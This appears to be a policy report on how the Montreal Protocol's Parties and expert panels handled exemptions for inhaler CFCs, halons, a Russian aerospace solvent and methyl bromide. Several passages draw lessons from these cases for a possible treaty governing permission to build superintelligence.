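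The high approval rate is weak evidence that the review was a formality, because governments screened the applications first and knew what TEAP would ask. The amounts requested also fell steeply. The European Community's authorisation fell from 5,000 tonnes for 1999 to 200 tonnes for 2008, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 April 2008* (2008). The Parties last authorised CFCs for American inhalers in 2008, for use in 2010, according to the Federal Register's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014).

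Developing countries then joined the process. In the first round, in 2009, they requested 2,400 tonnes, according to IPAC (2014), a consortium of inhaler manufacturers. The medical committee estimated that the same group of countries had used about 1,700 tonnes that year. Some of the difference may have been padding, but China's use was growing by 15% to 30% a year. By 2014 China was the only country still applying.

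China's requests received closer scrutiny than most. In July 2012, UNEP's *Draft decision on essential-use nominations for controlled substances for 2013* (2012) still listed two different figures for China, 395.82 and 386.82 tonnes. The Parties settled on 388.82 tonnes. They explained in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/3* that they had taken account of information China provided at the meeting about the use of CFCs in traditional medicine in remote areas. They also told China to supply more evidence if it applied for this use again, so that the medical committee could "evaluate the case fully". The Parties had therefore accepted at least part of China's argument before the experts had fully examined it.

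For 2015, China asked for 217 tonnes of CFCs and received 182.61, about 16% less, under UNEP's *Decision XXVI/2*. This was the last authorisation of CFCs for inhalers. Even here, the stocks test was not strict. The committee thought China's stockpiles might be enough but still recommended an exemption, expecting China to use the stockpiles first and make new CFCs only if absolutely necessary. APCTT's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016) reported that the remaining use would end in 2016.

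### How the rules tightened

The last exemption came twenty-one years after the first CFC-free inhaler. That inhaler, introduced in 1994, contained only salbutamol, which quickly opens the airways during an asthma attack. Patients used many other drugs, and each company had to reformulate its own products and get them approved country by country. The Parties kept the wording of the alternatives test but added conditions that made it progressively harder for applicants to rely on the lack of a substitute.

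The early conditions were mild. In 1994 the Parties asked governments to take steps such as teaching doctors and patients about other treatments. From 1996 they expected companies that wanted CFCs to show that they were working on replacements. In 1997 they required applicant governments to submit a transition strategy by January 1999. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (1998) set out the European Community's plan.

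Under Decision XII/2, adopted in 2000, a CFC inhaler for asthma or COPD that a developed country approved after 31 December 2000 had to pass the necessity and alternatives tests on its own, rather than rely on the general acceptance of inhalers as essential. The Parties defined a product by its brand or company, active ingredient and strength, which made it difficult to pass off a new inhaler as a version of an old one.

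Under the same decision, a country could declare that CFCs were no longer essential for a particular drug, and exporters then had to leave that market out of their requests. Austria and Belgium ruled out CFCs for all eleven fast-acting airway-opening drugs on the list UNEP kept for this purpose. A country with good substitutes could thus reduce another country's exemption without waiting for the other Parties to agree.

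By 2003 most developed countries had CFC-free salbutamol inhalers, but companies were still requesting CFCs to make the old kind. TEAP concluded that having a substitute on the market would not complete the switch unless governments also regulated. In response, the Parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision XV/5* that, from the start of their 2005 meeting, they would authorise no CFCs at all for a developed country that had not submitted a plan to end its domestic use of CFC salbutamol inhalers. The plan had to include a date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for those inhalers. Governments also had to break down every request by drug and by market, so that a company could not hide a replaceable product in a large total.

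Later conditions barred manufacturers from holding more than a year's supply of CFCs. Countries whose companies exported large amounts to the developing world also had to send each importing country a plan for switching those exports.

In 2008, with developing countries about to apply for the first time, the Parties extended most of these rules to them. Some of the old decisions contained deadlines that had already passed, as UNEP pointed out in a review, so the Parties set new ones. CFC inhalers that developing countries approved after 2008 no longer counted automatically as essential, though products already in registration had an extra year. The deadline for a transition strategy was January 2010.

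These conditions probably did more than refusals to end the exemptions, because the Parties refused so little. The conditions' effect is hard to separate from that of better inhalers and national laws, though, because they were partly designed to make governments pass such laws. The FDA's last major step was *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Flunisolide, etc.)* (2010), which withdrew essential status from seven CFC inhaler products. By the end of 2013, no CFC inhaler remained on the American list of essential uses.

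### Patients' access and cost

Patients had reasons to distrust substitutes that regulators considered equivalent. During the FDA's consultation, one respondent asked the agency to phase out long-acting CFC inhalers but keep the rescue inhalers that people use during an attack. The FDA replied that American law did not allow CFC use to continue once acceptable alternatives existed, so much depended on what counted as acceptable. It proposed to judge substitutes drug by drug and to keep a CFC product on the list until other products adequately served patients' needs.

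Judging exemptions drug by drug protected patients who needed a particular drug, but under a strict version of that rule, a company could have kept its exemption indefinitely by declining to develop a replacement. The FDA noted that some manufacturers were unlikely to reformulate because their sales were too small to justify the cost. It therefore proposed a second way to end a product's exemption after January 2005, if other CFC-free products fully met the needs of the patients who used it.

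In developing countries the main difficulty was price. The medical committee reported in 2010 that CFC-free inhalers from multinational companies could cost more than locally made CFC inhalers. A substitute could therefore pass the technical part of the alternatives test even though many poor patients who needed it could not afford it. The problem eased as manufacturers in developing countries began to make cheaper CFC-free inhalers. The committee then concluded that CFC inhalers containing salbutamol or beclomethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation, were no longer essential in most importing countries.

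Keeping the exemptions also carried some risk for patients. As other uses of CFCs ended, fewer plants had a reason to make them, and inhalers need a very pure grade. TEAP (2009) warned that supplies of suitable quality were uncertain after 2009. It advised that finishing the switch as quickly as possible was the best way to keep patients supplied. Making too much was also a problem, because someone would have to pay to destroy the surplus. In 2010 the committee counted about 951 tonnes of the two main inhaler CFCs in stockpiles in Venezuela and the United States, possibly enough for three years' needs outside China.

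IPAC supported the committee's advice on China's request for 2015, but acknowledged that it could not assess the request independently because it had no access to the supporting details. Because of commercial confidentiality, other outsiders also had to trust the committee's reading of the file. IPAC's members, including AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline, sold CFC-free inhalers and so had a commercial interest in the outcome.

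Most of the replacements used HFCs as propellants, so they still warmed the climate. The medical committee roughly estimated that an HFC inhaler had a tenth of the climate impact of a CFC one, and that a dry powder inhaler, which needs no propellant, had a hundredth. The Parties had accepted HFC inhalers as adequate substitutes without requiring them to be harmless. By 2014 several governments wanted to control HFCs, and IPAC asked for automatic protection for medical uses. It argued that the yearly essential-use process had required too much work from governments, experts and companies to be worth repeating for such a small source of emissions.

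## Halons and rocket solvents: one refusal and one time-limited permission

The Parties approved nearly every request for inhaler CFCs. But in 1993, when they first applied the same four tests, they approved none of the requests from governments for halons to fight fires. They later let Russia's aerospace industry keep using a CFC solvent, but they cut the amount over nine years and pressed Russia for an end date.

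### The first requests, for halons

Halons are bromine-containing chemicals that put out fires by interrupting the reactions in a flame. They leave no residue and do not conduct electricity, so they suited computer rooms, archives and aircraft. Users mostly installed halon 1301 in fixed systems that flood an enclosed space with gas, and kept halon 1211 in portable extinguishers. Developed countries had to stop producing halons by 1 January 1994.

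Governments had little time to apply for exemptions. They received guidelines on 29 March 1993 and had to submit nominations by 15 May, according to the Halons Technical Options Committee (1993), which reviewed the requests for TEAP. Many nominations contained too little information for the committee to analyse the fire risk in detail.

Some of the most important halon users never applied for an exemption. NASA and the armed forces of the United States, Russia, Sweden and the United Kingdom chose to rely on recycled halon, and no aircraft manufacturer applied. American users sent their government more than ten applications, but EPA's *Nominations for Exemptions to the Production and Import Phaseout* (1994) explains that the agency met their immediate needs without nominating any of them. Britain nominated some uses, then withdrew them because a users' consortium could supply recycled halon,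 as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *HL Deb 18 October 1993 vol 549 c40WA* (1993). The panel received requests from about a dozen countries.

The committee compared these requests with the halon that users could recycle. Applicants wanted just under 200 tonnes of halon 1301 for 1994. The world held about 66,000 tonnes, and the committee expected 5,400 tonnes of it to become available that year as owners retired equipment. The requests came to 3.7% of that 5,400 tonnes. For halon 1211, applicants wanted about 85 tonnes, or 7% of the 1,200 tonnes available for recycling.

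The committee also found substitutes for most of the nominated uses. Sprinklers, water mist or inert gases could protect computer rooms, medical records and museum collections, at least in new buildings. The committee knew of no proven alternative to halon for aircraft engines or for suppressing explosions in the crew compartments of military vehicles, but recycled halon could meet those needs.

Existing stocks were reason enough to turn down every request, so the committee did not rule on whether any of the uses was essential. It also advised against drawing up a list of essential uses, because such a list might slow the move away from halons. The lack of a ruling probably made the refusal easier to accept, since no government had to concede that its fire protection was unimportant.

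The committee also went beyond checking requests against the criteria, warning that exemptions would weaken efforts to organise recycling and discourage the development of replacements. This prediction about incentives comes close to the policy advice that TEAP's present terms of reference rule out.

TEAP endorsed the committee's unanimous recommendation, and the Parties adopted it by consensus in Bangkok in November 1993. They concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/14* that developed countries needed no halon production in 1994, because most uses had feasible alternatives and existing stocks were sufficient in quantity and quality. UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) records that several governments supported the finding and one announced that it had withdrawn its nomination. Only France applied for 1995, and TEAP again declined to recommend granting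 the request.

TEAP was also strict in the next round, which covered CFCs and industrial solvents. Governments nominated more than 200 uses, including an American request for CFCs in aerosol wasp killers. According to EPA, TEAP recommended exemptions only for inhalers, laboratory work and a solvent for bonding on the Space Shuttle.

The halon decision shows that governments will follow a panel's advice to refuse, but they gave up little by doing so. Users could still get halon from existing stock. Producers in developed countries had closed their plants or were about to, and small new batches would have been expensive. A government refused permission to build superintelligence would have no such stock, and would have much more reason to contest the advice.

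### How long recycled halon will last

The industry calls the remaining supply a halon bank. Cortina, who directed the Halon Recycling Corporation, explains that the term covers halon in working equipment as well as halon that recyclers store. A bank can therefore be spread across thousands of buildings and aircraft, with no central warehouse.

In Bangkok the Parties asked a UNEP office to keep a list of banks with halon for sale, to connect people retiring equipment with people who needed halon. The committee urged governments to make trade in recycled halon easier, so that one country would not destroy halon while another produced it.

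In 1991 the halons committee estimated that if production stopped in 1995, the halon 1301 in the bank could maintain existing equipment for at least 40 years. Its successor, TEAP's fire suppression committee, now expects the available supply to run out in 2035, give or take four years, according to UNEP's May 2026 report. The early forecast has held up fairly well, although developing countries were allowed to add to the supply by producing halons until 2010.

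| Year of estimate | Total halon 1301 (tonnes) | Available for reuse (tonnes) | Expected run-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | about 31,000 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

The total overstates the available supply because most of the halon is in equipment that owners intend to keep. When that equipment leaks or discharges, its owners refill it from the available supply, which therefore shrinks faster than the total. More than half of the world's halon 1301 is in Japan, and the committee does not count most of that as available.

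Other sources have yielded less than expected. A 2015 study estimated that shipbreaking could yield 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but Bangladesh and India reported only 22 tonnes over three years. The committee found that shipowners often remove the cylinders to use as spares before sending ships to the yards, and that thieves take others on the way. In 2025 the Parties also noted with concern that some owners were destroying halon 1301 to earn carbon credits.

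Civil aviation is the most exposed user because aircraft engines and cargo bays still depend on halon 1301. TEAP's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2016) reported that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, had approved a requirement to replace halon in the cargo bays of all new aircraft designs by 2024. TEAP then expected that no new design would need halon after that date. But in 2025, ICAO's member states asked its council to propose a revised deadline.

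A blend of carbon dioxide and a chemical called 2-BTP is a candidate for cargo compartments, but by May 2026 no aircraft manufacturer or aviation authority had approved it for that use. The European Union is also considering restrictions on PFAS, a large group of persistent fluorinated chemicals. An EU committee's draft opinion would give 2-BTP a 12-year grace period in hand-held extinguishers but none in the cargo blend.

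If the available halon runs out first, airlines will be unable to refill discharged or leaking systems and may have to ground aircraft that cannot legally fly without them. They could draw on reserves held by armed forces, oil companies and nuclear plants, but in most of the committee's published scenarios, those reserves would last only one to three more years. Governments could also apply for an essential-use exemption to make new halon, an option that ICAO's members raised in their 2025 resolution.

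The fire suppression committee doubts that the current procedure could handle such a request. A government must nominate a specific quantity for a specific year, and the committee does not think any single country could work out its own yearly aviation needs. It has suggested that the Parties consider changing the process.

The 1993 refusal may therefore prove only to have postponed new production. It still avoided more than thirty years of production for uses that recycled halon could supply. The easy supply of recycled halon may also have reduced the pressure on aviation to find substitutes, as the committee had feared exemptions would. Strict safety requirements and long aircraft design cycles also explain at least part of the delay, and it is hard to say how much faster the industry would have moved without the halon bank.

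### Russia's aerospace solvent

CFC-113 is a liquid solvent. P2 InfoHouse's *ODS-Free Aircraft Components Cleaning* describes its extensive use in American aircraft maintenance to clean metal, electronic and precision parts. Russia's aerospace industry was still using it a decade after the 1996 deadline.

A replacement solvent must clean a part without damaging it, so engineers have to test it on the materials it will touch. TEAP's chemicals committee repeatedly urged Russia to investigate which materials were compatible with the alternatives and to adopt newly designed equipment. Compatibility tests take time, and the committee accepted that some uses had no adequate substitute yet.

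Russia submitted its request for 2007 on 15 April 2006, several weeks late, and TEAP did not have time to review it in detail. TEAP still told governments that they might wish to consider a one-year exemption. In UNEP's *Decision XVIII/8*, the Parties granted the first permission, for 150 tonnes, before TEAP had finished examining the case. They also told Russia to provide the missing technical information, including why existing alternatives would not work.

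The table shows how the amounts and conditions changed in the Parties' later decisions.

| Year of use | Authorised (tonnes) | Main condition or development |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 150 | Russia to explain why alternatives would not work |
| 2008 | 140 | Russia ready to receive outside experts |
| 2009 | 130 | Valid only if TEAP identified no alternative usable by 2009 |
| 2010 | 120 | Russia to use best practices to limit emissions |
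| 2011 | 100 | Russia to speed up its phase-out |
| 2012 | 100 | Russia to cut use to 75 tonnes by 2015 and submit a final plan |
| 2013 | 95 | Russia's plan names 2016 as the end date |
| 2014 | 85 | Russia to aim to finish by 2016 |
| 2015 | 75 | Last authorisation |

The experts became more involved after the first year. In UNEP's *Decision XIX/14* (2007), the Parties noted that Russia was ready to receive a small group of specialists before February 2008. TEAP and its chemicals committee would nominate people with experience of replacing such solvents in the aerospace industry. These specialists would evaluate Russia's uses and recommend proven alternatives where they could. By UNEP's *Decision XXI/5*, two years later, Russia was cutting its use on a timetable it had developed with the committee.

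The Parties approved the 130 tonnes for 2009 in advance, on the condition that TEAP identified no alternative that Russia could adopt by then. This gave TEAP unusual influence, because finding an alternative would have cancelled the permission without another vote. A treaty on superintelligence could likewise make a permission lapse if a panel found that a stated safety condition no longer held.

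The Parties became less patient when progress slowed. In 2010 they noted the committee's call for greater efforts to introduce alternatives (UNEP's *Decision XXII/5*). The following year they approved another 100 tonnes, the first time the amount had not fallen. UNEP's *Decision XXIII/3* also required Russia to include in its next nomination a final phase-out plan with an expected end date, the steps for reducing use and the source of the CFC-113. Russia gave 2016 as the end date, as the Parties noted in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/4*.

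The last authorisation, in UNEP's *Decision XXVI/3*, was 75 tonnes for 2015, matching the cap the Parties had requested three years earlier. In October 2016 TEAP reported that Russia would phase out the solvent that year, completing the worldwide phase-out of CFC solvents.

It is less clear that the conditions made Russia move faster. Its use had already fallen by about 8% a year, from 241 tonnes in 2001 to 160 tonnes in 2006, and the authorised amount halved between 2007 and 2015, which is about the same rate. Keeping up that pace may have been an achievement, because the last uses of a chemical tend to be the hardest to replace. The conditions' clearest effect was on the end date. Russia's first nomination projected a gradual decline only as far as 2010, and Russia named a final year after the Parties demanded one.

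The Parties were also much more lenient about existing stocks than they had been with halons. TEAP's handbook tells governments to use up their own stockpiles before applying. TEAP had identified stocks of CFC-113 abroad by 2006, and in all eight decisions on the solvent the Parties asked Russia to consider importing from them, but never made it a condition of the exemption. Purity may have been an obstacle, since two of the decisions refer to CFC-113 "of the required quality", but the Parties did not say whether the foreign stocks fell short.

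The Parties refused one use and permitted the other because of the available alternatives, not the size of the environmental harm. The committee objected to the halon requests because users could get recycled halon, so a smaller request would have failed too. Russia's engineers had no proven substitute for the solvent in some of their work, and the Parties gave them time to find one. Russia's nine authorisations add up to 995 tonnes, equivalent to about 800 tonnes of CFC-11 at the treaty's ODP value of 0.8. The halon 1301 that governments requested for 1994 alone was equivalent to almost 2,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

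## Methyl bromide: when exemptions became a political contest

Governments usually accepted the experts' advice on inhalers, halons and solvents with little argument. But in November 2003 they could not agree on the advice about methyl bromide, a pesticide, and had to hold a special meeting to decide how much of it farmers could use after the ban.

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills insects, weeds, fungi and soil worms. Growers inject it into the ground before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and millers and exporters use it to fumigate buildings and cargo. In 1997 the Parties adjusted the treaty to end production and consumption in developed countries by 2005 and in developing countries by 2015. Developed countries had to make a 70% cut from 1991 levels by 2003.

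### A test that applicants judge for themselves

At the same 1997 meeting the Parties wrote separate exemption criteria for methyl bromide, set out in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A use is critical only if the government making the nomination determines two things:

- Market disruption: the lack of methyl bromide for that use "would result in a significant market disruption".
- Alternatives: the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits "the crops and circumstances of the nomination".

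Even then, the Parties should allow new production only if users have minimised their use and emissions, existing stocks are insufficient, and the applicant is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved. Developed countries must have research programmes for this purpose.

The Parties asked TEAP to review all of these points except market disruption. A government that wanted methyl bromide could decide for itself that going without would disrupt a market, whereas one that wanted CFCs for inhalers had to convince the other Parties that the use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. The Parties did not define "significant", or specify whether the relevant market was one region's strawberry crop or a whole country's fruit supply.

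American officials explained the looser criteria in the United States' *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003). They wrote that many countries had wanted to phase out methyl bromide, "and not agriculture". Most chemical substitutes were themselves highly toxic. US regulators took about 38 months on average to review a new pesticide, after the manufacturer had spent seven to ten years gathering data. A substitute that worked on one farm could also fail on another, because soils, pests and climates vary.

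These are good reasons to judge alternatives by crop and location, but weaker reasons to let the applicant alone decide whether the market test is met, because other governments can also consult agricultural statistics.

The emergency rules for methyl bromide are also looser than those for essential uses, which require the Secretariat to authorise the emergency supply first. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a government facing an emergency can use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide once it has notified the Secretariat, which reviews the case with TEAP afterwards.

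### The American request and the deadlock in Nairobi

In February 2003 the United States asked for 9,921 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005 and 9,445 tonnes for 2006, to cover sixteen uses. The 2005 request was 63% of the 15,838 tonnes that all governments requested in total for that year.

American officials had screened growers' requests before passing them on. More than 45 reviewers examined the applications and found that a substantial portion failed the criteria. The Department of Agriculture's research service had also spent $135.5 million on alternatives to methyl bromide over ten years.

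The request was still well above what the country was already allowed. Leahy (2004), in *A Step Backwards for the Ozone Layer*, reported that the Parties eventually limited use to 35% of the 1991 level, with anything above 30% to come from stocks. Those percentages and the tonnages in the final decision imply a 1991 baseline of about 25,500 tonnes. The American request for 2005 was therefore about 39% of the baseline, while the limit for 2003 and 2004 was 30%. If the Parties had granted it in full, the United States could have consumed more methyl bromide in the first year of the ban than in the year before.

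The experts had given governments little help with this. In October 2003 TEAP sorted the nominations into four categories. It labelled a nomination "noted" when its methyl bromide committee could not work out why an alternative was unsuitable but accepted the applicant's statement that it was. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004), this category held 47 nominations from nine Parties, for 10,514 tonnes. That was about two-thirds of the total tonnage.

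Governments met in Nairobi the following month. IISD's *Summary report, 10–14 November 2003* (2003) recounts that the American delegate urged them to approve the amounts TEAP had supported, saying that farmers had no substitutes. The European Community wanted exemptions to be temporary and requests to fall every year. Switzerland objected to exemptions that helped a country continue or increase its production. Uganda and Côte d'Ivoire wanted exemptions for developing countries as well. India Environment Portal's *The US and the EU clash again* (2003) reports that the United States warned it might override the treaty if the others did not meet its demand.

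The Parties left Nairobi without agreeing on the nominations, the conditions for granting them, the next cuts for developing countries or the committee's working procedures. They told TEAP to reclassify each "noted" request as "recommended", "not recommended" or "unable to assess". By March 2004 the committee had recommended 44 of the 47 requests at least in part, for 8,511 tonnes, or 81% of the amount in question. It is hard to tell how much new evidence supported these firmer labels.

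### The special meeting of March 2004

At the special meeting in Montreal, the United States proposed a three-year plan with a "double cap", which set one limit on total use and a lower one on new production. Growers would make up the difference from stocks. US use would fall from 9,446 tonnes in 2005 to 8,425 in 2007.

TEAP had warned that approvals for more than one year might discourage the development of alternatives, and several countries agreed. One environmental group called multi-year exemptions a blank cheque. Developing countries complained that some of them had promised to give up methyl bromide early, assuming that rich countries would soon stop using it too. Their farmers now had to compete with growers who still used it on the same crops.

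The Parties compromised by keeping the double cap but granting exemptions for 2005 only. The table gives the results in tonnes. The total for authorised use comes from India Environment Portal's *Disruptive US* (2004), and the total for new production includes the European Community's joint ceiling.

| Applicant | Nominated | Recommended by TEAP | Authorised use | Of which new production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
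| United States | 9,921 | 8,942 | 8,942 | 7,659 |
| All applicants | 15,838 | 13,158 | 13,438 | 12,053 |

Tomatoes, strawberries, peppers, and crops in the melon and cucumber family accounted for 78% of the American amount. The authorised total exceeded TEAP's recommendation by 280 tonnes, probably because the Parties gave Spain more for its strawberries and TEAP corrected its figures for Italy.

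The compromise let American growers use 35% of the 1991 amount, five percentage points more than the country was allowed to consume the year before, but still limited new production to 30%. The Europeans kept the annual review.

The Parties approved 85% of the methyl bromide tonnage that governments had requested, compared with 99.7% of the CFC tonnage requested for inhalers at their 2003 meeting. Approval rates depend on how much governments request, so the lower rate alone does not show that the methyl bromide review was stricter. Requests for inhaler CFCs were shrinking, while the largest methyl bromide request exceeded the applicant's existing limit.

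In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/3*, the Parties described the exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations" and acknowledged that feasible alternatives existed for most uses. Forty countries and the European Community also signed a declaration that they would aim to end critical uses as soon as possible. The signatories included Italy, Spain and Japan, which had just received exemptions, but not the United States.

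The dispute also delayed tighter controls in developing countries. The Parties were due to agree in 2003 on further cuts for these countries between 2005 and 2015. Several of them refused to discuss dates until they knew how much methyl bromide rich countries would go on using, and the Parties put off the decision, "preferably" until 2006.

### Pressure on the methyl bromide committee

The clearest attempt to influence the experts was made publicly. During the Montreal meeting, a representative of California's strawberry growers said that TEAP's recommendation for them was too low and asked for 1,542 tonnes. Jonathan Banks, a co-chair of the methyl bromide committee, replied that the argument was strong and he agreed with the new figure.

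The European Community's delegate objected that this was unfair to countries whose growers were not in the room, and asked what procedure the panel was following. Banks explained that he had only repeated the growers' number and had not meant to endorse it. He added that the committee could not change a recommendation during a meeting. The Parties could grant the extra amount themselves or send the request back for proper review, and they sent it back.

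The procedure worked only because another government objected. TEAP's disclosure and recusal rules would not have helped, since they cover the financial interests of the panel's members and the pressure came from an outside lobby. Growers' associations, fumigation firms and chemical companies attended in large numbers, and far fewer environmental groups did.

A less visible weakness was the committee's dependence on information from applicants. A grower knows the local soil and pests, and an expert on another continent can rarely show that the grower is wrong about them. The "noted" category made this dependence explicit. TEAP had also recommended a substantial number of requests because local or national regulations prohibited an otherwise available alternative, so a government could qualify for an exemption partly because of its own rules.

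The economic test caused the most lasting trouble. As with essential uses, the Parties had left "economically feasible" undefined. The committee had no agreed point at which a grower's loss from using an alternative became too great, whether 5% of revenue or 50%, and it asked for guidance in 2004. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*, the Parties told each applicant to describe its own method for showing that alternatives were uneconomic, and told TEAP to use that method when assessing the claim. They suggested seven figures that applicants might report, such as the change in profit margin and the loss per hectare, but set no thresholds. TEAP could therefore check an applicant's arithmetic but had no common standard for rejecting the conclusion.

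Governments also limited how strict the committee could be. In February 2004 TEAP announced that it would change its standard for reviewing nominations. It recommended against exemptions where similar businesses nearby were already using a registered alternative commercially. The United States and eight other countries responded in a joint statement that only the Parties could change the standards, and that the panel should not apply any the Parties had not yet endorsed.

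This principle is hard to fault, since the Parties are supposed to choose the criteria. But the government defending it had submitted the largest request and benefited from a delay in tightening the test. A panel on superintelligence would be in a similar position if the governments that wrote its safety criteria also hosted the companies applying for permission.

The committee's advice may still have been right. TEAP cut the requests by 17%, and some growers probably lacked a workable substitute. But the experts had little basis for rejecting a claim of need when the applicant supplied both the evidence and the method for judging it.

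### Reforms and the end of the exemptions

The Parties responded by reviewing the committee, which had 35 members and two co-chairs. About 30% of the members came from developing countries, below the target of half. A working group of 24 governments examined how long members should serve, what they should disclose, and whether enough of them had practical experience of replacing methyl bromide. In November 2004 the Parties adopted decisions on the committee's procedures and financial support, both listed in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Sixteenth Meeting of the Parties*.

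Other changes made the process more transparent. The Secretariat began posting a summary of each nomination online within ten days of receiving it. Countries that wanted exemptions after 2005 had to submit a national strategy for ending critical uses. In 2007 the Parties required a written explanation before any significant change to the assessment method. They also required the use of gas-tight plastic films and similar techniques wherever feasible.

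One reform may have made it harder for the committee to refuse requests. If it declined to recommend part of a nomination, it had to explain why and cite the relevant studies where possible. The same decision set no equivalent rule for approvals, so refusals took more work.

The amounts did not fall immediately. In late 2004 the Parties added more than 2,600 tonnes for 2005, which brought that year's total to about 16,000. They also approved over 11,700 tonnes for 2006 and another 3,000 provisionally, according to Down To Earth (2004). They held a second special meeting in July 2005 to settle the disputed part. That December, EPA (2005) authorised a further 611 tonnes from stocks for American users. This brought total authorised use in the United States for 2005 to about 9,550 tonnes, 96% of the original request, although some of the addition was for newly listed uses.

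The European Commission's *Commission Decision* for 2005, by contrast, allowed 2,777 tonnes of methyl bromide, about 30% less than the ceiling the Parties had set for the Community in March 2004. The Commission had found that growers had adopted alternatives more widely since member states drew up their requests. The Parties' figure was a maximum, and a government that reviewed its nomination a year later could find that it needed much less.

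After that, the requests shrank. The Parties recorded "significant reductions" in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/6*, on exemptions for 2011 and 2012, and *Decision XXX/9*, on those for 2019 and 2020. According to UNEP's May 2026 report, TEAP received the last nomination in 2025 and none in 2026. Including cuts made before the exemptions began, governments have phased out about 62,000 tonnes of controlled use over 30 years.

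The best defence of the process is that exemptions critics expected to become permanent ended after twenty years, about as long as those for inhalers lasted. The flexibility may also have kept the largest user inside the treaty. Some governments had argued at the special meeting that too little flexibility would block agreement altogether, and the reported American warning in Nairobi makes that plausible.

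But the end came much later than the experts had advised. In Nairobi a TEAP co-chair had told governments to plan for a full phase-out within three to six years, and said that an abundant supply of methyl bromide was prolonging its use. Part of the delay arose because developing countries could not apply for exemptions until their own deadline passed in 2015. It is unclear how much the panel contributed to the decline, since better alternatives and higher prices also reduced demand.

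### NRDC v. EPA and what "binding" means

While diplomats argued over the amounts, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued EPA over the rule that put the 2005 exemption into effect. The suit tested whether the conditions on those amounts had any legal force. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided the case in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

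EPA had authorised the full 8,942 tonnes of use and 7,659 tonnes of new production. NRDC argued that the Parties' decisions also required the agency to subtract existing stocks from new production, reserve those stocks for critical uses, and check again whether the total was the smallest feasible amount.

EPA would not disclose the size of the national stockpile. The court noted that, on the evidence before it, the stockpile seemed at least as large as the country's entire critical-use allocation for 2005. When the US government submitted its request in 2003, it expected its "limited existing stocks" to run out before 2005. If the court was right, American growers might have needed little or no new production that year, provided the stockpile's owners were willing to sell.

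To bring the case, NRDC had to show that the rule would harm its members. One of its experts estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths, more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and more than 700 cataracts. EPA estimated that the rule gave a person a 1 in 129,000 lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer. The judges inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule, and let the case proceed. Nobody could make a calculation like this for a permit to build superintelligence, because there is no agreed model of how the permitted activity would cause harm.

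NRDC then lost on the main question. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA may grant exemptions only as far as they are consistent with the Montreal Protocol, which the Act defines as the treaty text plus adjustments and amendments in force. The court held that the Parties' exemption decisions were none of these. The treaty lets the Parties "decide to permit" critical uses but does not mention conditions. Judge Raymond Randolph called this an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce.

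Randolph also saw a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress would have given lawmaking power to a yearly international meeting, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. He imagined a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and said nobody would think this had changed American law. After EPA issued its rule, the Parties also met again and did not start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the United States. Randolph concluded that the decisions were political commitments, enforceable "not through the federal courts, but through international negotiations".

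A second judge, Harry Edwards, agreed with the result but stressed that the ruling was narrow. The court had not decided, for example, whether an international tribunal's judgment would bind American courts. The label "political commitment" is also open to question, as suggested by the subtitle of *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. A government can owe a legal duty to other governments even if its own citizens cannot enforce that duty in court.

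Whether exemption decisions are "binding" therefore depends on which part is in dispute. The phase-out date is part of the treaty, and in the United States it is also domestic law. There is a strong argument that the tonnage limit binds governments internationally, because the treaty prohibits any production that the Parties have not permitted. EPA had stayed within the limit, so the court did not have to consider a government that exceeded it. The judges refused to enforce the conditions, such as using stocks first and keeping the amount to a minimum.

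For superintelligence this would be a serious gap. A permit to build it would probably consist mostly of conditions, such as testing, security and outside supervision, with no tonnage limit to enforce instead. Negotiators could write the main conditions into the treaty, or provide that a permit takes effect only after the applicant's government has made them part of its own law. Otherwise, at least in the United States, enforcement would depend on other governments being willing to complain, and they did not use the procedure they had for this in the case of methyl bromide.

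### The uncapped exemption for quarantine

Quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, the largest remaining use of methyl bromide, have never needed a nomination because the treaty's limits do not apply to them. Quarantine treatments stop listed pests from entering or spreading in a country, and exporters carry out pre-shipment treatments to meet official requirements. Governments must report the amounts used, but TEAP does not review them in advance and the Parties do not vote on them.

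Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes in this way in 2024, according to UNEP's May 2026 report. That is more than the new production the Parties allowed the United States in 2005, at the height of the dispute. India and the United States together accounted for almost half of the 2024 use. The atmospheric concentration of methyl bromide had been falling as controlled uses ended, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019. The committee expects little further improvement unless countries cut the 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes emitted each year from quarantine treatments or unknown sources.

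Who classifies a use matters a great deal because only one category has a limit. The United States is the only Party that counts fumigating soil for nursery plants as quarantine. Other governments treated the same practice as a controlled use and phased it out. The United States used as much as 1,476 tonnes this way in 2009. The amount seems to have fallen since, but the committee has no accurate figures. A ban on superintelligence with an open-ended exception for defence or safety research would give governments a similar reason to relabel their projects.

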